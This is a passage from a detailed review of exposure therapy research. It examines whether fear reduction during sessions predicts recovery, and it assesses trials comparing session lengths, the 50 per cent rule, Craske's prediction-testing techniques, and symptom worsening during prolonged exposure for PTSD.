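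Correlations also weaken when the patients in a sample differ little from one another. Baker and colleagues kept only students whose distress reached at least 70 in a first test, and they suspect that the most fearful people declined to take part. Elsner and colleagues excluded 15 patients whose fear was too low or too brief for a full 45 minutes of exposure, which removed some of those who had calmed down fastest. If selection halves the spread of fear reduction in a sample, a true correlation of .40 shrinks to about .21. This may help explain why initial activation so rarely predicts outcome, because therapists choose exercises that will frighten everyone, which leaves few patients with low activation to compare.

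Other problems inflate the correlations, including selective reporting and having the same person rate both fear and outcome on the same day. Severity can bias them in either direction. More severe patients may calm down less and recover less, which would create a positive correlation, but they also start with higher fear, so their fear has more room to drop. Researchers therefore can't treat the published correlations as a minimum and assume that better ratings would reveal a strong predictor.

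### Poor, or weak and inconsistent?

"Poor predictor" is accurate in the sense that a therapist can't use today's distress ratings to tell how a particular patient will do. A correlation of .26 is too small for that, and it disappeared when the same patients repeated the same exercise. The halving rule was no better a predictor in children.

Fear reduction, both within and between sessions, is better described as a "weak and inconsistent predictor" of outcome than as a "poor predictor", which suggests that researchers have looked carefully and found nothing. They have found positive links in the pooled studies, in the first exposure for OCD, and from one session to the next in PTSD. They have also found links close to zero, often in samples too small to rule out a modest one. For initial activation, even "weak and inconsistent" overstates the evidence, because some studies find a positive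 link with outcome and others a negative one.

None of these results suggests that high distress predicts better recovery. In the panic studies, patients who reported more fear did worse, and in PTSD, more variable distress during a session did not predict improvement by the next session. To find out whether a fall in fear itself helps patients recover, researchers have to vary how far fear falls and compare the outcomes.

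## Trials that changed how far fear fell during sessions

Patients whose fear falls a lot during exposure may also have milder problems, sleep better or trust their therapist more, and any of these could explain why they recover. Random assignment deals with this problem. If a coin toss decides whether a patient waits in a supermarket queue until she feels calm or leaves after ten minutes, nothing about her can affect which she does. With enough patients, the two groups start out alike on average, so a clear difference in recovery must come from how therapists treated them.

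Researchers can't directly control how far fear falls, so they assign a rule, such as a shorter exercise or permission to leave early, and then have to check that fear fell less under it. If it did, and both groups recover equally well, patients do not need the larger fall. This result would not justify keeping people distressed, since the group that stayed more frightened would have recovered no better.

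### Leaving while fear is high

Foa and Kozak thought that a patient who left at the peak of fear would conclude that leaving had saved them. In 1986, the year they published their theory, Stanley Rachman, Michelle Craske and two colleagues reported an experiment in which one group of patients with agoraphobia stayed in each feared situation until their fear had dropped. The other group could leave while their fear was still high, but had to go back once they had calmed down. Both groups improved by about the same amount, and leaving did not make patients more fearful or avoidant. Studies from 1982 and 1984 had suggested the same.

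The patients who left early had less chance to calm down inside the shop or on the bus, but they calmed down outside and then returned. The experiment therefore doesn't show that leaving and staying away, as Ruth did for two years, is harmless. It was also small and could have missed a modest advantage for staying.

### Shorter sessions for PTSD

A standard session of prolonged exposure lasts 90 minutes, and patients spend about 40 of them recounting the trauma. Shortening this part gives their distress less time to fall. Van Minnen and Foa (2006), in *The effect of imaginal exposure length on outcome of treatment for PTSD*, compared 60 patients who had 60-minute periods of imaginal exposure with 32 who had 30-minute periods. Distress fell less during the shorter periods, but PTSD symptoms improved as much. Patients were not randomised, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, which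 makes this evidence weaker than that from the randomised trials that followed.

Nacasch, Huppert and colleagues (2015), in *Are 60-Minute Prolonged Exposure Sessions With 20-Minute Imaginal Exposure to Traumatic Memories*, randomly assigned 39 veterans to 90-minute sessions with 40 minutes of imaginal exposure or 60-minute sessions with 20. An evaluator who did not know each veteran's treatment assessed their symptoms. In this noninferiority trial, the researchers tested whether they could rule out that the shorter sessions were worse than the longer ones by more than an acceptable margin set in advance. They could, both after treatment and six months later.

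Distress fell less in the veterans who had shorter sessions, both within and between sessions, but their negative beliefs weakened as much as in the longer-session group. Across all the veterans, distress reduction between sessions, but not within them, was associated with better outcomes.

If between-session reduction caused the veterans' recovery, the group with less of it should have recovered less, but no such difference appeared. Falling peaks may have correlated with recovery because they were a sign of it rather than its cause. The difference may also have been too small to detect with only about 20 veterans in each group.

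Foa then led a larger trial because military clinics work in 60-minute appointments, according to CDMRP's *Military Operational Medicine (JPC-5)*, a page from the US military programme that funded the trial. Her team randomly assigned 160 active-duty service members with PTSD to 60-minute or 90-minute sessions. CDMRP describes the sessions as identical except that the shorter ones had less imaginal exposure. Foa and her colleagues again found the shorter sessions noninferior to the longer ones.

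This is the best evidence that therapists can shorten the sessions. It is less direct evidence about whether falling fear matters, because equal outcomes help answer that question only if distress fell less in the shorter sessions, as it had among Nacasch's veterans. Twenty minutes is also long enough for some patients to calm down considerably. Patients in prolonged exposure also practise at home, where they can stay in an avoided situation for as long as they like. These trials compared smaller reductions in fear with larger ones, and none included a group with no reduction.

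These results are more credible because Foa was an author of all three studies. Her original theory gave within-session reduction a central role, so she had no obvious reason to want to find it unnecessary.

### Halving fear or testing a prediction

Craske's group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) tested the 50 per cent rule. In *A randomized controlled trial comparing two processes of exposure therapy*, Treanor, Zbozinek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 89 adults with social anxiety disorder or panic disorder to one of two nine-session treatments. Patients in the fear-reduction arm followed the 50 per cent rule, with a limit of 45 minutes. Those in the prediction arm, which was based on Craske's model, stopped once they had tested a prediction about harm.

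trials.co's *Optimizing Exposure Therapy for Anxiety Disorders (OptEx)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists two primary outcomes, the measures on which the researchers had committed themselves to judging the treatments. One was an interviewer's rating of severity from 0 to 8. The other was a standard questionnaire on the patient's own disorder. The results in the table come from Simply Psychology's *New Exposure Therapy Focus Improves Anxiety Treatment*, a summary of the trial for general readers.

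| Measure | Prediction testing | Fear reduction | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewer-rated severity | No difference | No difference | Primary |
| Self-reported symptoms at follow-up | No difference | No difference | Primary |
| Fall in self-reported symptoms during treatment | Faster | Slower | Secondary or exploratory |
| Clinically significant change straight after treatment | 43% | 13% | Secondary or exploratory |
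| Fall in fear during a public-speaking task | Larger | Smaller | Secondary or exploratory |
| Time spent on exposure in session | 11.05 minutes | 28.20 minutes | Describes the treatment |

Patients improved in both arms. The fear-reduction arm did no better on any measure, even though the halving rule kept its patients in exposure two and a half times as long. If the times are averages per session, patients in that arm spent about three and three-quarter hours on exposure over the eight sessions that included it, compared with an hour and a half in the other arm.

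Sessions lasted an hour in both arms, so the shorter exposures in the prediction arm left time to plan the test and discuss what the patient had learned. That discussion may have helped as much as the exposure did.

#### How much weight the secondary results can bear

The large difference between 43% and 13% is less certain than it looks. "Clinically significant change" usually means that a patient's score has improved by more than measurement error and moved into the healthy range. When many patients finish near such a cut-off, a small average advantage can move a good number of them past it. The result was also measured right after treatment, and self-reported symptoms did not differ at follow-up.

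The sample size also makes the difference between the arms uncertain. If all 89 patients provided scores and the arms were about equal in size, the percentages represent roughly 19 people in one arm and 6 in the other, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 48 percentage points. Missing scores would widen that range.

Some differences could also have arisen by chance because the trial measured many outcomes. The registry entry lists eleven secondary outcomes, two of which the researchers stopped collecting in March 2020 because of COVID-19. If the treatments were equally effective and the other nine outcomes were independent, there would still be a 37% chance of at least one significant difference. Several results favoured the prediction arm, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but they all relied on patients' own reports and so are not independent.

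The lack of a difference on the primary outcomes needs similar caution. Treanor and colleagues designed the trial to test whether one treatment was better, not whether the two were equivalent. With about 45 patients in each arm, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 standard deviations, which is fairly large for two active treatments. Even the planned enrolment of 120 listed in the registry would have lowered that difference only to about 0.5. The trial could easily have missed a smaller advantage for either treatment.

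#### What differed between the arms

The arms differed in much more than when an exercise ended. Patients in the fear-reduction arm moved up a hierarchy, while those in the prediction arm varied the settings and used several other techniques from Craske's list, including combined cues, occasional bad outcomes and reminders of what they had learned. If the prediction arm really was better, any of these differences could be the reason, and only trials that test one technique at a time can separate their effects.

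Patients rated their fear in the fear-reduction arm and the likelihood of harm in the prediction arm, so the ratings don't show how much the arms differed in either process. Fear probably fell less in the prediction arm, where patients had much less time to calm down. Patients in the fear-reduction arm must often have noticed that nobody laughed at them or that they did not faint. The trial therefore compares two ways of organising treatment, each of which probably involved both processes to some extent.

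#### Allegiance

Trials tend to favour the treatment their investigators believe in, a pattern called allegiance. Craske developed the inhibitory model and was the trial's principal investigator. The therapists were doctoral students in her department, and she and Treanor supervised them in both arms. The students would have known which treatment Craske preferred, and could have unintentionally delivered it with more conviction.

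Patients knew which approach they were receiving because the first session explained it. Only the interviewers did not know, and their ratings showed no difference between treatments. The advantages for Craske's treatment appeared in patients' own reports, which a therapist's enthusiasm would be most likely to affect. But a small real advantage could produce the same pattern, since repeated questionnaires may detect changes that a single rating from 0 to 8 misses. The investigators' allegiance makes the lack of a difference on the primary outcomes more convincing, because they had reason to hope for one.

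#### Other comparisons of the two approaches

A pilot trial in panic disorder with agoraphobia found a clearer advantage for testing beliefs. Patients in both arms had only 3.25 hours of exposure in total. Those who used it to disprove their beliefs improved more in anxiety, panic and avoidance than those who waited for fear to decline, and they got further on a standard test walk with less anxiety. The effects were very large (1.7 to 2.7 standard deviations), but they may be exaggerated, as estimates from small trials often are.

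*Traditional Exposure Therapy Versus the Inhibitory Learning Approach*, a conference poster by Nadel, Rogers and colleagues (2025), compared the two models in a much larger sample of 1,328 people with OCD. The number of patients who responded to treatment did not differ significantly (*p* = .138). If the groups were the same size and about half the patients responded, that result corresponds to a gap of around four percentage points, and a gap of 30 points like the one at UCLA would be very unlikely. However, the poster does not describe random assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start. The patients also had a different disorder from those at UCLA.

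Patients who waited for their fear to fall also got better, so none of these comparisons suggests that the halving rule makes exposure ineffective. Treanor and colleagues had no untreated group, so we can't tell from their trial how much of the improvement came from treatment. But the similar results in both arms suggest that much of the benefit came from what the arms shared, including repeated contact with the feared situation and practice at home.

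### Which patients revised their predictions

In *Positive and negative affect influence learning during exposure therapy* (2026), Rosenberg, Treanor and colleagues reanalyzed the trial's data to find out why some patients learn less from an exercise than others. They used ratings from the second, fifth and ninth sessions for the 77 of 89 patients with usable records, 41 in the prediction arm and 36 in the fear-reduction arm. Before treatment, these patients reported far more negative emotion than is typical (an average of 3.1 per questionnaire item, against 1.6) and less positive emotion (2.1 against 3.1).

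In the prediction arm, the analysis separated each patient's average level of emotion from changes in it during treatment. Patients who had more negative emotion on average than other patients revised their predictions less after the exercises they had expected to go worst. But when a patient had more negative emotion than usual for them, it made no clear difference after the researchers controlled for positive emotion. Positive emotion showed the reverse pattern. Patients revised their predictions less when they had less of it than usual for them, and this link remained after the researchers controlled for negative emotion.

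Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that some patients explain the good result away. For example, a patient who gives a talk without anyone laughing or walking out may decide that the audience was too polite to show what it thought. This is easier in social anxiety, which most of the sample had, because rejection can be hard to see. A patient with panic disorder who expected to faint can more easily tell that it didn't happen.

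In the fear-reduction arm, neither kind of emotion was related to how far fear fell. Therapists usually ended an exercise when fear had halved, so most patients showed a similar fall whatever their mood, and the result is weak evidence about whether emotion affects learning in that arm. The researchers did not preregister the analysis or test whether patients who revised their predictions less also recovered less.

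Their advice to therapists is tentative. They do not recommend trying to calm patients during an exercise, since their results gave no sign that a temporary drop in negative emotion would help. For patients with a lot of negative emotion, they suggest starting with exercises in which the patient expects about a 50% chance of harm, and saving more extreme predictions for later. This is hard to reconcile with Craske's advice to make the gap between prediction and result as large as possible. The trial can't show which approach is better, because its therapists designed exercises to test predictions of 50% or more, which left few milder ones for comparison.

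## Trials of techniques that maximise surprise or keep fear high

Patients can recover even if their fear falls little during a session, but this doesn't mean therapists should keep them frightened. Some therapists try to raise fear as far as they can, and Craske advises therapists to make what happens during exposure differ as much as possible from what patients predict. Researchers have tested both approaches by randomly assigning people to exposure with or without the added technique.

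### Provoking symptoms whenever fear dropped

Richter and colleagues ran the most direct test of the advice to maximise fear. Their 124 patients with panic disorder and agoraphobia all spent three sessions on exercises, such as hyperventilating, that bring on bodily sensations. In the next five sessions they took a bus ride, faced the situations they feared most and repeated the bus ride. The two arms differed only during these five sessions. Patients in the ordinary arm noticed and tolerated whatever fear arose. Patients in the other arm also had to raise their fear again whenever it dropped by two points out of ten, either by repeating an exercise that brought on their symptoms or by describing what they thought might go wrong.

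The instruction raised fear in the situations that patients feared most. The table shows average ratings in those situations from the 82 patients who recorded their exposures on a study phone.

| Rating | Ordinary exposure | Added fear | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily sensations (0–10) | 3.9 | 4.8 | .048 |
| Fear in the first ten minutes (0–10) | 2.7 | 4.2 | < .001 |
| Peak fear (0–10) | 4.2 | 5.2 | .053 |
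| Fear at the end (0–10) | 1.3 | 1.8 | .125 |
| Expected chance of harm | 16.6% | 16.6% | .981 |

On the bus rides, the instruction made no significant difference to fear. Some patients were not afraid of buses, and the equipment that recorded their bodily responses may have distracted others.

When treatment ended, patients in the added-fear arm had improved less on two of the four primary outcomes: the scale of panic and agoraphobia symptoms described in the first section, and a clinician's rating of overall severity from 1 to 7. The severity rating fell by 1.2 points with added fear and by 1.9 points without it. The arms did not differ significantly in avoidance or general anxiety. Richter and colleagues did not correct for testing several outcomes, but both differences (*p* = .004 and .008) would remain significant after a standard correction for four tests. Four months later, the arms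 did not differ significantly on any primary outcome.

Patients in the added-fear arm kept improving after treatment, while the others stayed at about the same level on the two outcomes where they had been ahead. This could be a "desirable difficulty" whose benefit appeared late, but the added-fear patients only caught up with the others. The reason for the late improvement is unclear because both arms had two booster sessions after the main treatment, and 53 of the 124 patients had dropped out by the four-month assessment.

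These results also fit poorly with the original emotional processing theory. Patients in the added-fear arm were more afraid early in the exercises, and their fear then fell further, by about 2.5 points compared with 1.4. Foa and Kozak had counted both as signs that treatment was working. Richter and colleagues suggest that too much fear may have kept patients from taking in corrective information. The average peak of about 5 out of 10 doesn't look overwhelming, but it includes many repeated exercises, and some peaks were probably much higher.

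The added-fear arm had harder exercises, but patients in both arms generally stayed until their fear was low. The trial therefore did not test what happens when patients leave an exercise frightened.

The trial was also a partial test of deepened extinction, since patients had worked on their bodily sensations in earlier sessions and now brought them on in a shop or on a bus. Combining cues should help by raising the expectation of harm, but patients in the two arms expected the same amount of harm, so the added sensations apparently increased fear without increasing surprise. The measure of expected harm was insensitive because it averaged four possible disasters, so a patient who was certain of fainting but ruled out the other three would have scored only 25%.

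An earlier, smaller trial by Craske and colleagues (1997) seems to favour provoking symptoms. Patients with panic disorder and agoraphobia improved more, and more durably, when therapists combined real-life exposure with exercises that provoke symptoms than when they combined it with breathing retraining. However, patients may use breathing exercises to keep panic away, which would make the exercises a safety behaviour. The trial therefore compared provoking symptoms with controlling them, and no group received real-life exposure alone.

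Many therapists are reluctant to use exposure because they worry about how intense fear affects patients. Richter and colleagues' results should reassure them that they don't need to increase fear for treatment to work, and that patients whose therapists did so were, on average, no worse off four months later.

### Nine trials of Craske's techniques

The psychologist Marike Kooistra's dissertation, *Great expectations*, lists nine trials, all published since Craske's 2014 article, of techniques from the inhibitory learning model. Together the trials had 742 participants, a third of them in one trial. Most of the techniques were meant to increase surprise or vary the practice.

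| Technique | Participants | Groups compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger surprise | 50 young people with a specific phobia | Large steps; small steps | Small steps reduced the phobia more |
| Larger surprise | 249 adults afraid of public speaking | Exposure that tested predictions; questioning thoughts before exposure; exposure alone | Exposure alone did worst; no significant difference between the other two |
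| Larger surprise | 45 adults with spider phobia | Questioning thoughts after exposure; before exposure; stress management | Stress management did worst; no difference between the other two |
| Larger surprise | 52 women with obesity | Food exposure to test predictions; food exposure for habituation; no exposure | No difference between the two kinds of exposure in how much they ate |
| Varied cues and settings | 58 adults with spider phobia | One or several cues, in one or several settings | Less return of fear with several cues; no benefit from several settings |
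| Varied cues and settings | 134 adults with snake phobia | Several settings; several cues; both | Lowest expectation of harm with several settings; no reported effect on symptoms |
| Varied practice | 40 adults with an obsessional thought | Gradual exposure; variable exposure | No significant difference |
| Fewer safety behaviours | 60 adults with spider phobia | No safety behaviours; limited use | No significant difference |
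| Several techniques | 54 adults with health anxiety | Craske's techniques; exposure for habituation | No significant difference |

Kooistra concludes that none of the nine trials shows the techniques improve symptoms. That is slightly too strong, because Kooistra's own table marks the results for public speaking and for varied spider cues as mixed. In most of the other trials the techniques made no difference, and in the trial that compared large and small steps, the approach closer to Craske's advice did worse.

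The list leaves out the UCLA trial and the apparently non-randomised comparison of 1,328 people with OCD, both described in the previous section.

### Larger surprises and smaller steps

The clearest result against maximising surprise comes from *Treating specific phobia in youth* (De Jong et al., 2023), a study of young people aged 8 to 17. De Jong and colleagues expected large steps to work better than small ones, because a child who attempts something very frightening has more to be surprised by and more fear to lose. A child with a dog phobia who takes large steps might go straight from looking at a dog across a field to stroking it. A child who takes small steps might first walk towards the dog, then stand beside it, then touch its back while the owner holds its head.

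As De Jong and colleagues intended, children taking large steps started the exercises more afraid, and the results contradicted the children's predictions by a wider margin. Yet phobias became less severe in the small-step group, both after treatment and a month later. Children in that group also made more progress towards their own goals, such as visiting a friend who has a dog. The groups did not differ on tests of what the children could bring themselves to do.

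Sessions were equally long in both groups, so children who took small steps did more exercises, and more varied ones. De Jong and colleagues think this may explain why they did better. If so, the trial shows only that a few big surprises helped less than many smaller ones in the same amount of time, not that surprise is useless. Therapists face the same choice in an ordinary appointment. The result also puts two of Craske's recommendations, surprise and variety, in conflict, because the group with less surprise had more variety.

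The largest trial on Kooistra's list tested whether therapists should question patients' predictions before or after exposure. Craske recommends waiting until afterwards, to preserve the surprise. In *Cognitive restructuring before exposure therapy or behavioral experiments* (2025), Johnco and colleagues randomly assigned 249 adults with a fear of public speaking to one of three versions of an intensive session. One group tested their predictions by giving speeches and then compared the results with what they had expected. Another questioned their anxious thoughts before giving speeches. The third gave speeches without any explicit work on their predictions.

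Anxiety fell more in both groups that worked on their predictions than in the group that only gave speeches. This is the best evidence on the list for paying attention to what patients expect, but it is much weaker evidence for maximising surprise. The group that questioned its thoughts after the speeches did only slightly better than the group that did so beforehand, and the difference was not statistically significant. Working on predictions afterwards changed them more and took less time, which may be reason enough to prefer it.

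A smaller trial, *Expectancy violation during exposure therapy* (2022), made the same comparison in 45 people with spider phobia. Fear, avoidance and beliefs improved about equally whether participants questioned their thoughts before or after exposure. But each group had only about 15 people, so the trial had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was very large, around one standard deviation.

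These results suggest that, for someone like Ruth, discussing her prediction with her therapist at some point matters more than entering the shop completely convinced she will faint. If she needs a short conversation beforehand to go in, the trials give little reason to withhold it.

### Varied practice and safety behaviours

The results for varied practice are hard to reconcile. In the 2015 trial by Shiban and colleagues, people with spider phobia had less return of fear at a follow-up test if they had practised with several spider cues, but practising in several settings made no difference. The finding for cues supports varied practice on the measure Craske cares about most.

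Jessup and colleagues found something close to the reverse in people with snake phobia. Those who practised in several settings expected less harm afterwards than those who practised with several cues, or with several cues and several settings. All three groups used some form of variety, and none repeated one exercise in one place, so the trial can't show whether variety helps. For that reason, Kooistra's description of it as a result against Craske's approach fits poorly.

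Jacoby and colleagues compared gradual with variable exposure in 40 people who had an obsessional thought and found no significant difference in OCD symptoms between the groups. With 20 people per group, the trial was too small to rule out a moderate advantage for either approach.

Blakey and colleagues compared giving up safety behaviours at once, as Craske prefers, with limited use of them in 60 people with spider phobia. The groups did not differ significantly in their fear of spiders or in how close they could get to one. They also found their treatments about equally acceptable, although critics of the strict approach have argued that limited use of safety behaviours makes exposure more tolerable, so that more people agree to do it.

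A person might wear gloves to pick up a spider only at first, or wear them every time and conclude that the gloves prevented a bite. The trial's result is more relevant to the first case. It does not show that Ruth could carry her tranquilliser indefinitely and still learn that she can manage without it.

No trial on the list tested deepened extinction or occasional reinforced extinction on its own. For these techniques, therapists still have to rely mainly on laboratory findings and indirect tests such as Richter and colleagues' trial.

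### Testing predictions about trauma memories

Participants in the nine trials were not seeking treatment. Kooistra, Schoorl and colleagues (2025) tested the emphasis on surprise in 60 patients who were about to start treatment for PTSD. Their study, *Maximizing expectancy violation and exposure outcomes in patients with PTSD*, randomly assigned the patients to one of two 90-minute sessions.

In one arm, patients recounted the trauma repeatedly for up to an hour, as in ordinary prolonged exposure, and then discussed the experience. In the other, they first named what they feared would happen if they faced the memory, such as suffocating or fainting, and then tested that prediction in several shorter exercises. The therapist could leave the room if their presence made the patient feel safer. Before the exercises, patients rated their feared outcome 68% likely on average, and they found the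 prediction wrong in 81 of 88 exercises.

A week later, the two groups had improved by similar amounts. Scores on a 0-to-80 PTSD questionnaire had fallen from 55.5 to 48.2 with prediction testing and from 54.9 to 49.3 without it. To measure fear of the memory, the researchers played each patient a three-minute recording that described their trauma. Peak distress while listening fell by about 7 points out of 100 in both groups, and changes in heart rate and skin conductance did not differ significantly between them.

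Concern about possible disasters, such as collapsing or being attacked again, fell more in the prediction-testing arm (from 41 to 27 out of 100) than in the comparison arm (from 33 to 29). Patients who were less concerned at the end of the session also tended to have fewer symptoms a week later. This would fit the idea that testing predictions changes beliefs first and symptoms later. But the prediction-testing arm started with higher concern, and unusually high scores tend to fall on a second measurement anyway. The researchers had also not yet validated the questionnaire.

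The control patients may have had much of the same benefit, because they also talked about their experience and any new insights after the exposure. In the public-speaking trial, by contrast, the control participants did no explicit work on their predictions, which may be why that work made a visible difference.

Because one session cannot show what a whole treatment would do, another study in *Great expectations* tried the full set of techniques with nine PTSD patients over 12 sessions in four weeks. The patients worked on three traumatic memories instead of one, and in many sessions they drew cards to decide which to recount. They went straight to the most distressing parts instead of building up to them. The researchers also changed the furniture and smell of the therapy room, alternated between two therapists and held some sessions by video. In a parallel study, ten patients had ordinary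 prolonged exposure with one therapist in one room.

The researchers asked all the patients to rate their symptoms and their two main predictions of harm every day, starting 12 to 18 days before treatment, so that they could compare each patient's progress with that patient's own earlier ratings. By three months after the start of treatment, six of the nine patients who had Craske's techniques and seven of the ten who had ordinary prolonged exposure showed reliable improvement on a clinical interview. There were too few patients to establish which treatment works better, but the results show no sign of a large advantage for Craske's techniques.

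The daily ratings are more informative about how the treatments might work. Predictions of harm fell steadily in both groups, by about 0.6 points a day with Craske's techniques and 0.7 with ordinary exposure, even though therapists in the ordinary treatment never asked patients to state a prediction before an exercise. Patients' belief that they could tolerate distress rose significantly only in ordinary exposure. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the inhibitory learning model, since patients in ordinary exposure had been told that their distress would diminish, while those in the other group had been told that they could learn to withstand it.

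Symptoms also rose by about 3 points out of 32 when treatment with Craske's techniques began, but did not rise significantly when ordinary exposure began. Starting with the worst memories might explain the rise. It did not last, and no patient in either group finished with reliably worse symptoms than before treatment.

One older experiment did favour a focus on predictions. Kooistra and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Deacon and colleagues in which people with panic-related fears repeatedly brought on bodily sensations until they estimated the chance of harm at below 5%. These participants improved more than people who followed a standard procedure based on fear reduction, but they also did more repetitions, so the extra practice could account for the difference.

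### Why the trials may have missed a benefit

Kooistra's studies found no advantage for Craske's techniques, but Kooistra also gives several reasons why the existing trials could have missed one, and supporters of the model can use most of these reasons to defend it.

Many participants were from analogue samples, meaning they came from universities or the general public and had milder problems than people in clinics. A student who dislikes speeches may improve with almost any kind of practice, which makes it hard to detect the advantage of a better technique. This is a fair criticism of the trials, but supporters of the model can't rely on it heavily, because the case for the techniques rests largely on conditioning experiments with animals and healthy volunteers, who are even less like patients.

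Short follow-ups are a more serious problem because Craske designed her techniques largely to keep fear from returning later, and a test one week after a single session is too early to show much of this. But the longer studies offer little support for a delayed advantage. Children who took large steps were still behind after a month, and Richter and colleagues found no advantage for added fear after four months. None of these follow-ups is long enough to show whether the techniques reduce relapse over a year or more.

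Researchers also disagree about what counts as maximising surprise. Some take larger steps, others delay the discussion of anxious thoughts, and others ask patients to state a prediction before each exercise. A null result for one method is weak evidence about the others. Kooistra attributes the disagreement partly to the model, which does not specify how to define or measure the optimal violation of an expectation. Until its supporters specify this, they can explain almost any disappointing result by saying that the surprise was too small or of the wrong kind.

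Testable feared outcomes are harder to find in PTSD. Before the single-session trial, patients rated their concern about 24 possible outcomes of facing a reminder of the trauma. They were most concerned about being unable to think, at 62 out of 100, followed by being unable to function and becoming a victim again. Concern about dying averaged 22. Inability to think is harder to test than fainting, and some patients can't name any feared outcome beyond the exposure being awful. Guilt, shame and anger can also matter as much as fear in PTSD, and testing a prediction about danger may not change them. Craske's published guidance mostly concerns real-life situations, so therapists have had to work out how to apply it to memories.

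Kooistra's most convincing explanation is that ordinary exposure already contradicts what patients expect. A woman who expects to lose her mind if she recounts an assault can notice after 40 minutes of recounting it that she has not, whether or not the therapist wrote her prediction down beforehand. The daily ratings support this explanation, since predictions of harm declined without any special effort to test them. Trials that added cognitive restructuring to prolonged exposure also support it, since the addition did not change beliefs or reduce symptoms any further.

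This explanation is consistent with much of Craske's theory but weakens the case for her techniques. Changed expectations could be an important reason why exposure works, even if therapists might gain little from trying to change them faster. Any gain would be small compared with the effect of exposure itself, so a trial would need many patients to detect it. Richter and colleagues note that both of their treatments worked so well that there may have been little room for improvement.

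According to Kooistra, training courses often present Craske's approach as the correct way to deliver exposure. Kooistra considers it "one possible way of delivering exposure, but not the only way", and sees no evidence that it produces worse results overall. Its more demanding forms could still have a drawback if patients refuse to start with their worst fear or stop coming. The single-session PTSD trial is only partly reassuring on this point. Patients rated the session with prediction testing as very burdensome, at 84 out of 100, but they rated ordinary exposure at 78, and the difference was not statistically significant.

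## Symptom worsening and dropout during prolonged exposure for PTSD

The patients in Kooistra's trial found even a single session burdensome, and a full course of prolonged exposure has 8 to 15 sessions, with homework in between. Many therapists worry that the treatment will make some patients worse or lead them to drop out, and this worry affects who gets treated. *Symptom exacerbations in trauma-focused treatments* (Larsen, Wiltsey Stirman and colleagues, 2016) cites a study of six specialist PTSD programmes run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Only 6.3% of new patients there received prolonged exposure or cognitive processing therapy, in which patients learn to question their beliefs about the trauma.

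### A course of treatment

In the first session, the therapist explains the treatment and teaches a breathing exercise. In the second, the patient and therapist list the situations the patient avoids, and the patient goes home with a first task, such as staying in the car park of a busy shop.

Imaginal exposure usually starts in the third session. Patients close their eyes and repeatedly tell the story of their trauma in the present tense, then discuss it with the therapist. They listen to a recording of this every day at home and keep practising in situations they have avoided. In the last session, they plan how to handle setbacks.

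One might expect symptoms to rise after the third session, when someone who has spent years avoiding a memory starts hearing an account of it every day. In *Veterans' experiences of somatic experiencing and prolonged exposure therapies*, Harwood-Gross, Elias and colleagues (2025) interviewed Israeli veterans who had taken part in a trial of prolonged exposure and a body-focused therapy. One veteran described "two days of being crushed" after each session of prolonged exposure and had wanted to quit more than once. Another felt relief only in the last three weeks, after getting worse for two months. A third drew strength from a workbook's warning about setbacks.

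These accounts show that people can have a very hard time during treatment and still feel better at the end. The researchers interviewed veterans after therapy and had no final interviews with the five who dropped out, so the accounts don't show how many people find treatment too hard.

### When a rise in symptoms counts as worsening

Questionnaire scores go up and down even when a patient's condition stays the same. Researchers therefore count a rise as a symptom exacerbation only if it is larger than the questionnaire's measurement error. Krüger, Ehring and colleagues (2014), in *Sudden losses and sudden gains during a DBT-PTSD treatment*, show the calculation for a common PTSD questionnaire scored from 0 to 51. It uses the standard deviation of people's scores (10.54) and the correlation between scores taken two to three weeks apart (.83):

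- **Error in one score** = 10.54 × √(1 − 0.83) = 4.35
- **Error in the difference between two scores** = √(2 × 4.35²) = 6.15

Scores are whole numbers, so a rise must be at least 7 points to count as an exacerbation. For example, a patient who scored 30 before her second session would meet this threshold with a score of 38 before her fourth, but not with a 36.

Some recorded exacerbations are probably measurement error, because this threshold is low. If measurement errors follow a bell curve, about 15% of patients whose symptoms have not changed will score at least 7 points higher the next time. Larsen and colleagues found a rise of this size in 14.7% of their patients between the first assessment and the second session, before any of them had recounted the trauma in treatment.

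The questionnaire can also miss brief distress. It covers the past week, so two terrible days followed by five ordinary ones may hardly change the score.

### Worsening when imaginal exposure begins

Foa, Zoellner and colleagues (2002), in *Does Imaginal Exposure Exacerbate PTSD Symptoms?*, studied 76 women with chronic PTSD. Some began imaginal exposure in the third session and others began later, so the researchers could compare the two groups just before the fourth session. By then, symptoms had worsened in 15.4% of those who had started (about six women) and 2.9% of those who had not (about one woman), but the difference was not statistically significant. Women whose symptoms worsened benefited as much from treatment as the others and were no more likely to drop out.

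Larsen and colleagues studied 192 women with PTSD after rape or assault, using data from two earlier trials. The women had received prolonged exposure or one of two versions of cognitive processing therapy. In the standard version, patients write a detailed account of the trauma after the third session and read it every day. The other version leaves out the account.

| Treatment | Women | Exacerbation at session 4 | Exacerbation at any point |
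|---|---|---|---|
| Prolonged exposure | 60 | 15.0% | 20.0% |
| Cognitive processing therapy | 98 | 13.4% | 28.6% |
| Cognitive processing therapy without the account | 34 | 2.9% | 14.7% |

Larsen and colleagues found no significant differences between the treatments. But at session 4, about 15% of the women who had begun to recount the trauma had worsened, compared with about 3% of those who had not, which is almost the same pattern as in the 2002 study. Combining the two studies gives about 14% and 3%, a gap that chance would produce only once or twice in a hundred samples. This calculation is rough because the studies used different treatments and schedules, but it suggests that facing the memory causes a short-term rise in symptoms for roughly one patient in ten.

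Most of the increases in symptoms were brief. In Larsen and colleagues' study, symptoms rose by 11.4 points on average, and 64% of the women who got worse had a matching fall by the next assessment, about a week later, though four women never had one.

### Final symptoms after an exacerbation

Foa and colleagues found no link between getting worse during treatment and having more symptoms at the end, but Larsen and colleagues found one. In their study, women who had an exacerbation at any point finished treatment with an average symptom score of 15.5, and 47% of them still had PTSD. The other women averaged 10.2, and 13% still had PTSD.

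The findings differ partly because the researchers counted different rises in symptoms. Foa and colleagues looked at rises at the start of imaginal exposure. When Larsen and colleagues looked only at rises at session 4, the final scores were 14.0 and 11.1, which did not differ significantly. A rise near the end of treatment also leaves little time to recover before the final assessment, which would by itself link late rises to worse outcomes. The short recovery time can't be the whole explanation, because women who got worse in the first half of treatment also had somewhat higher scores later.

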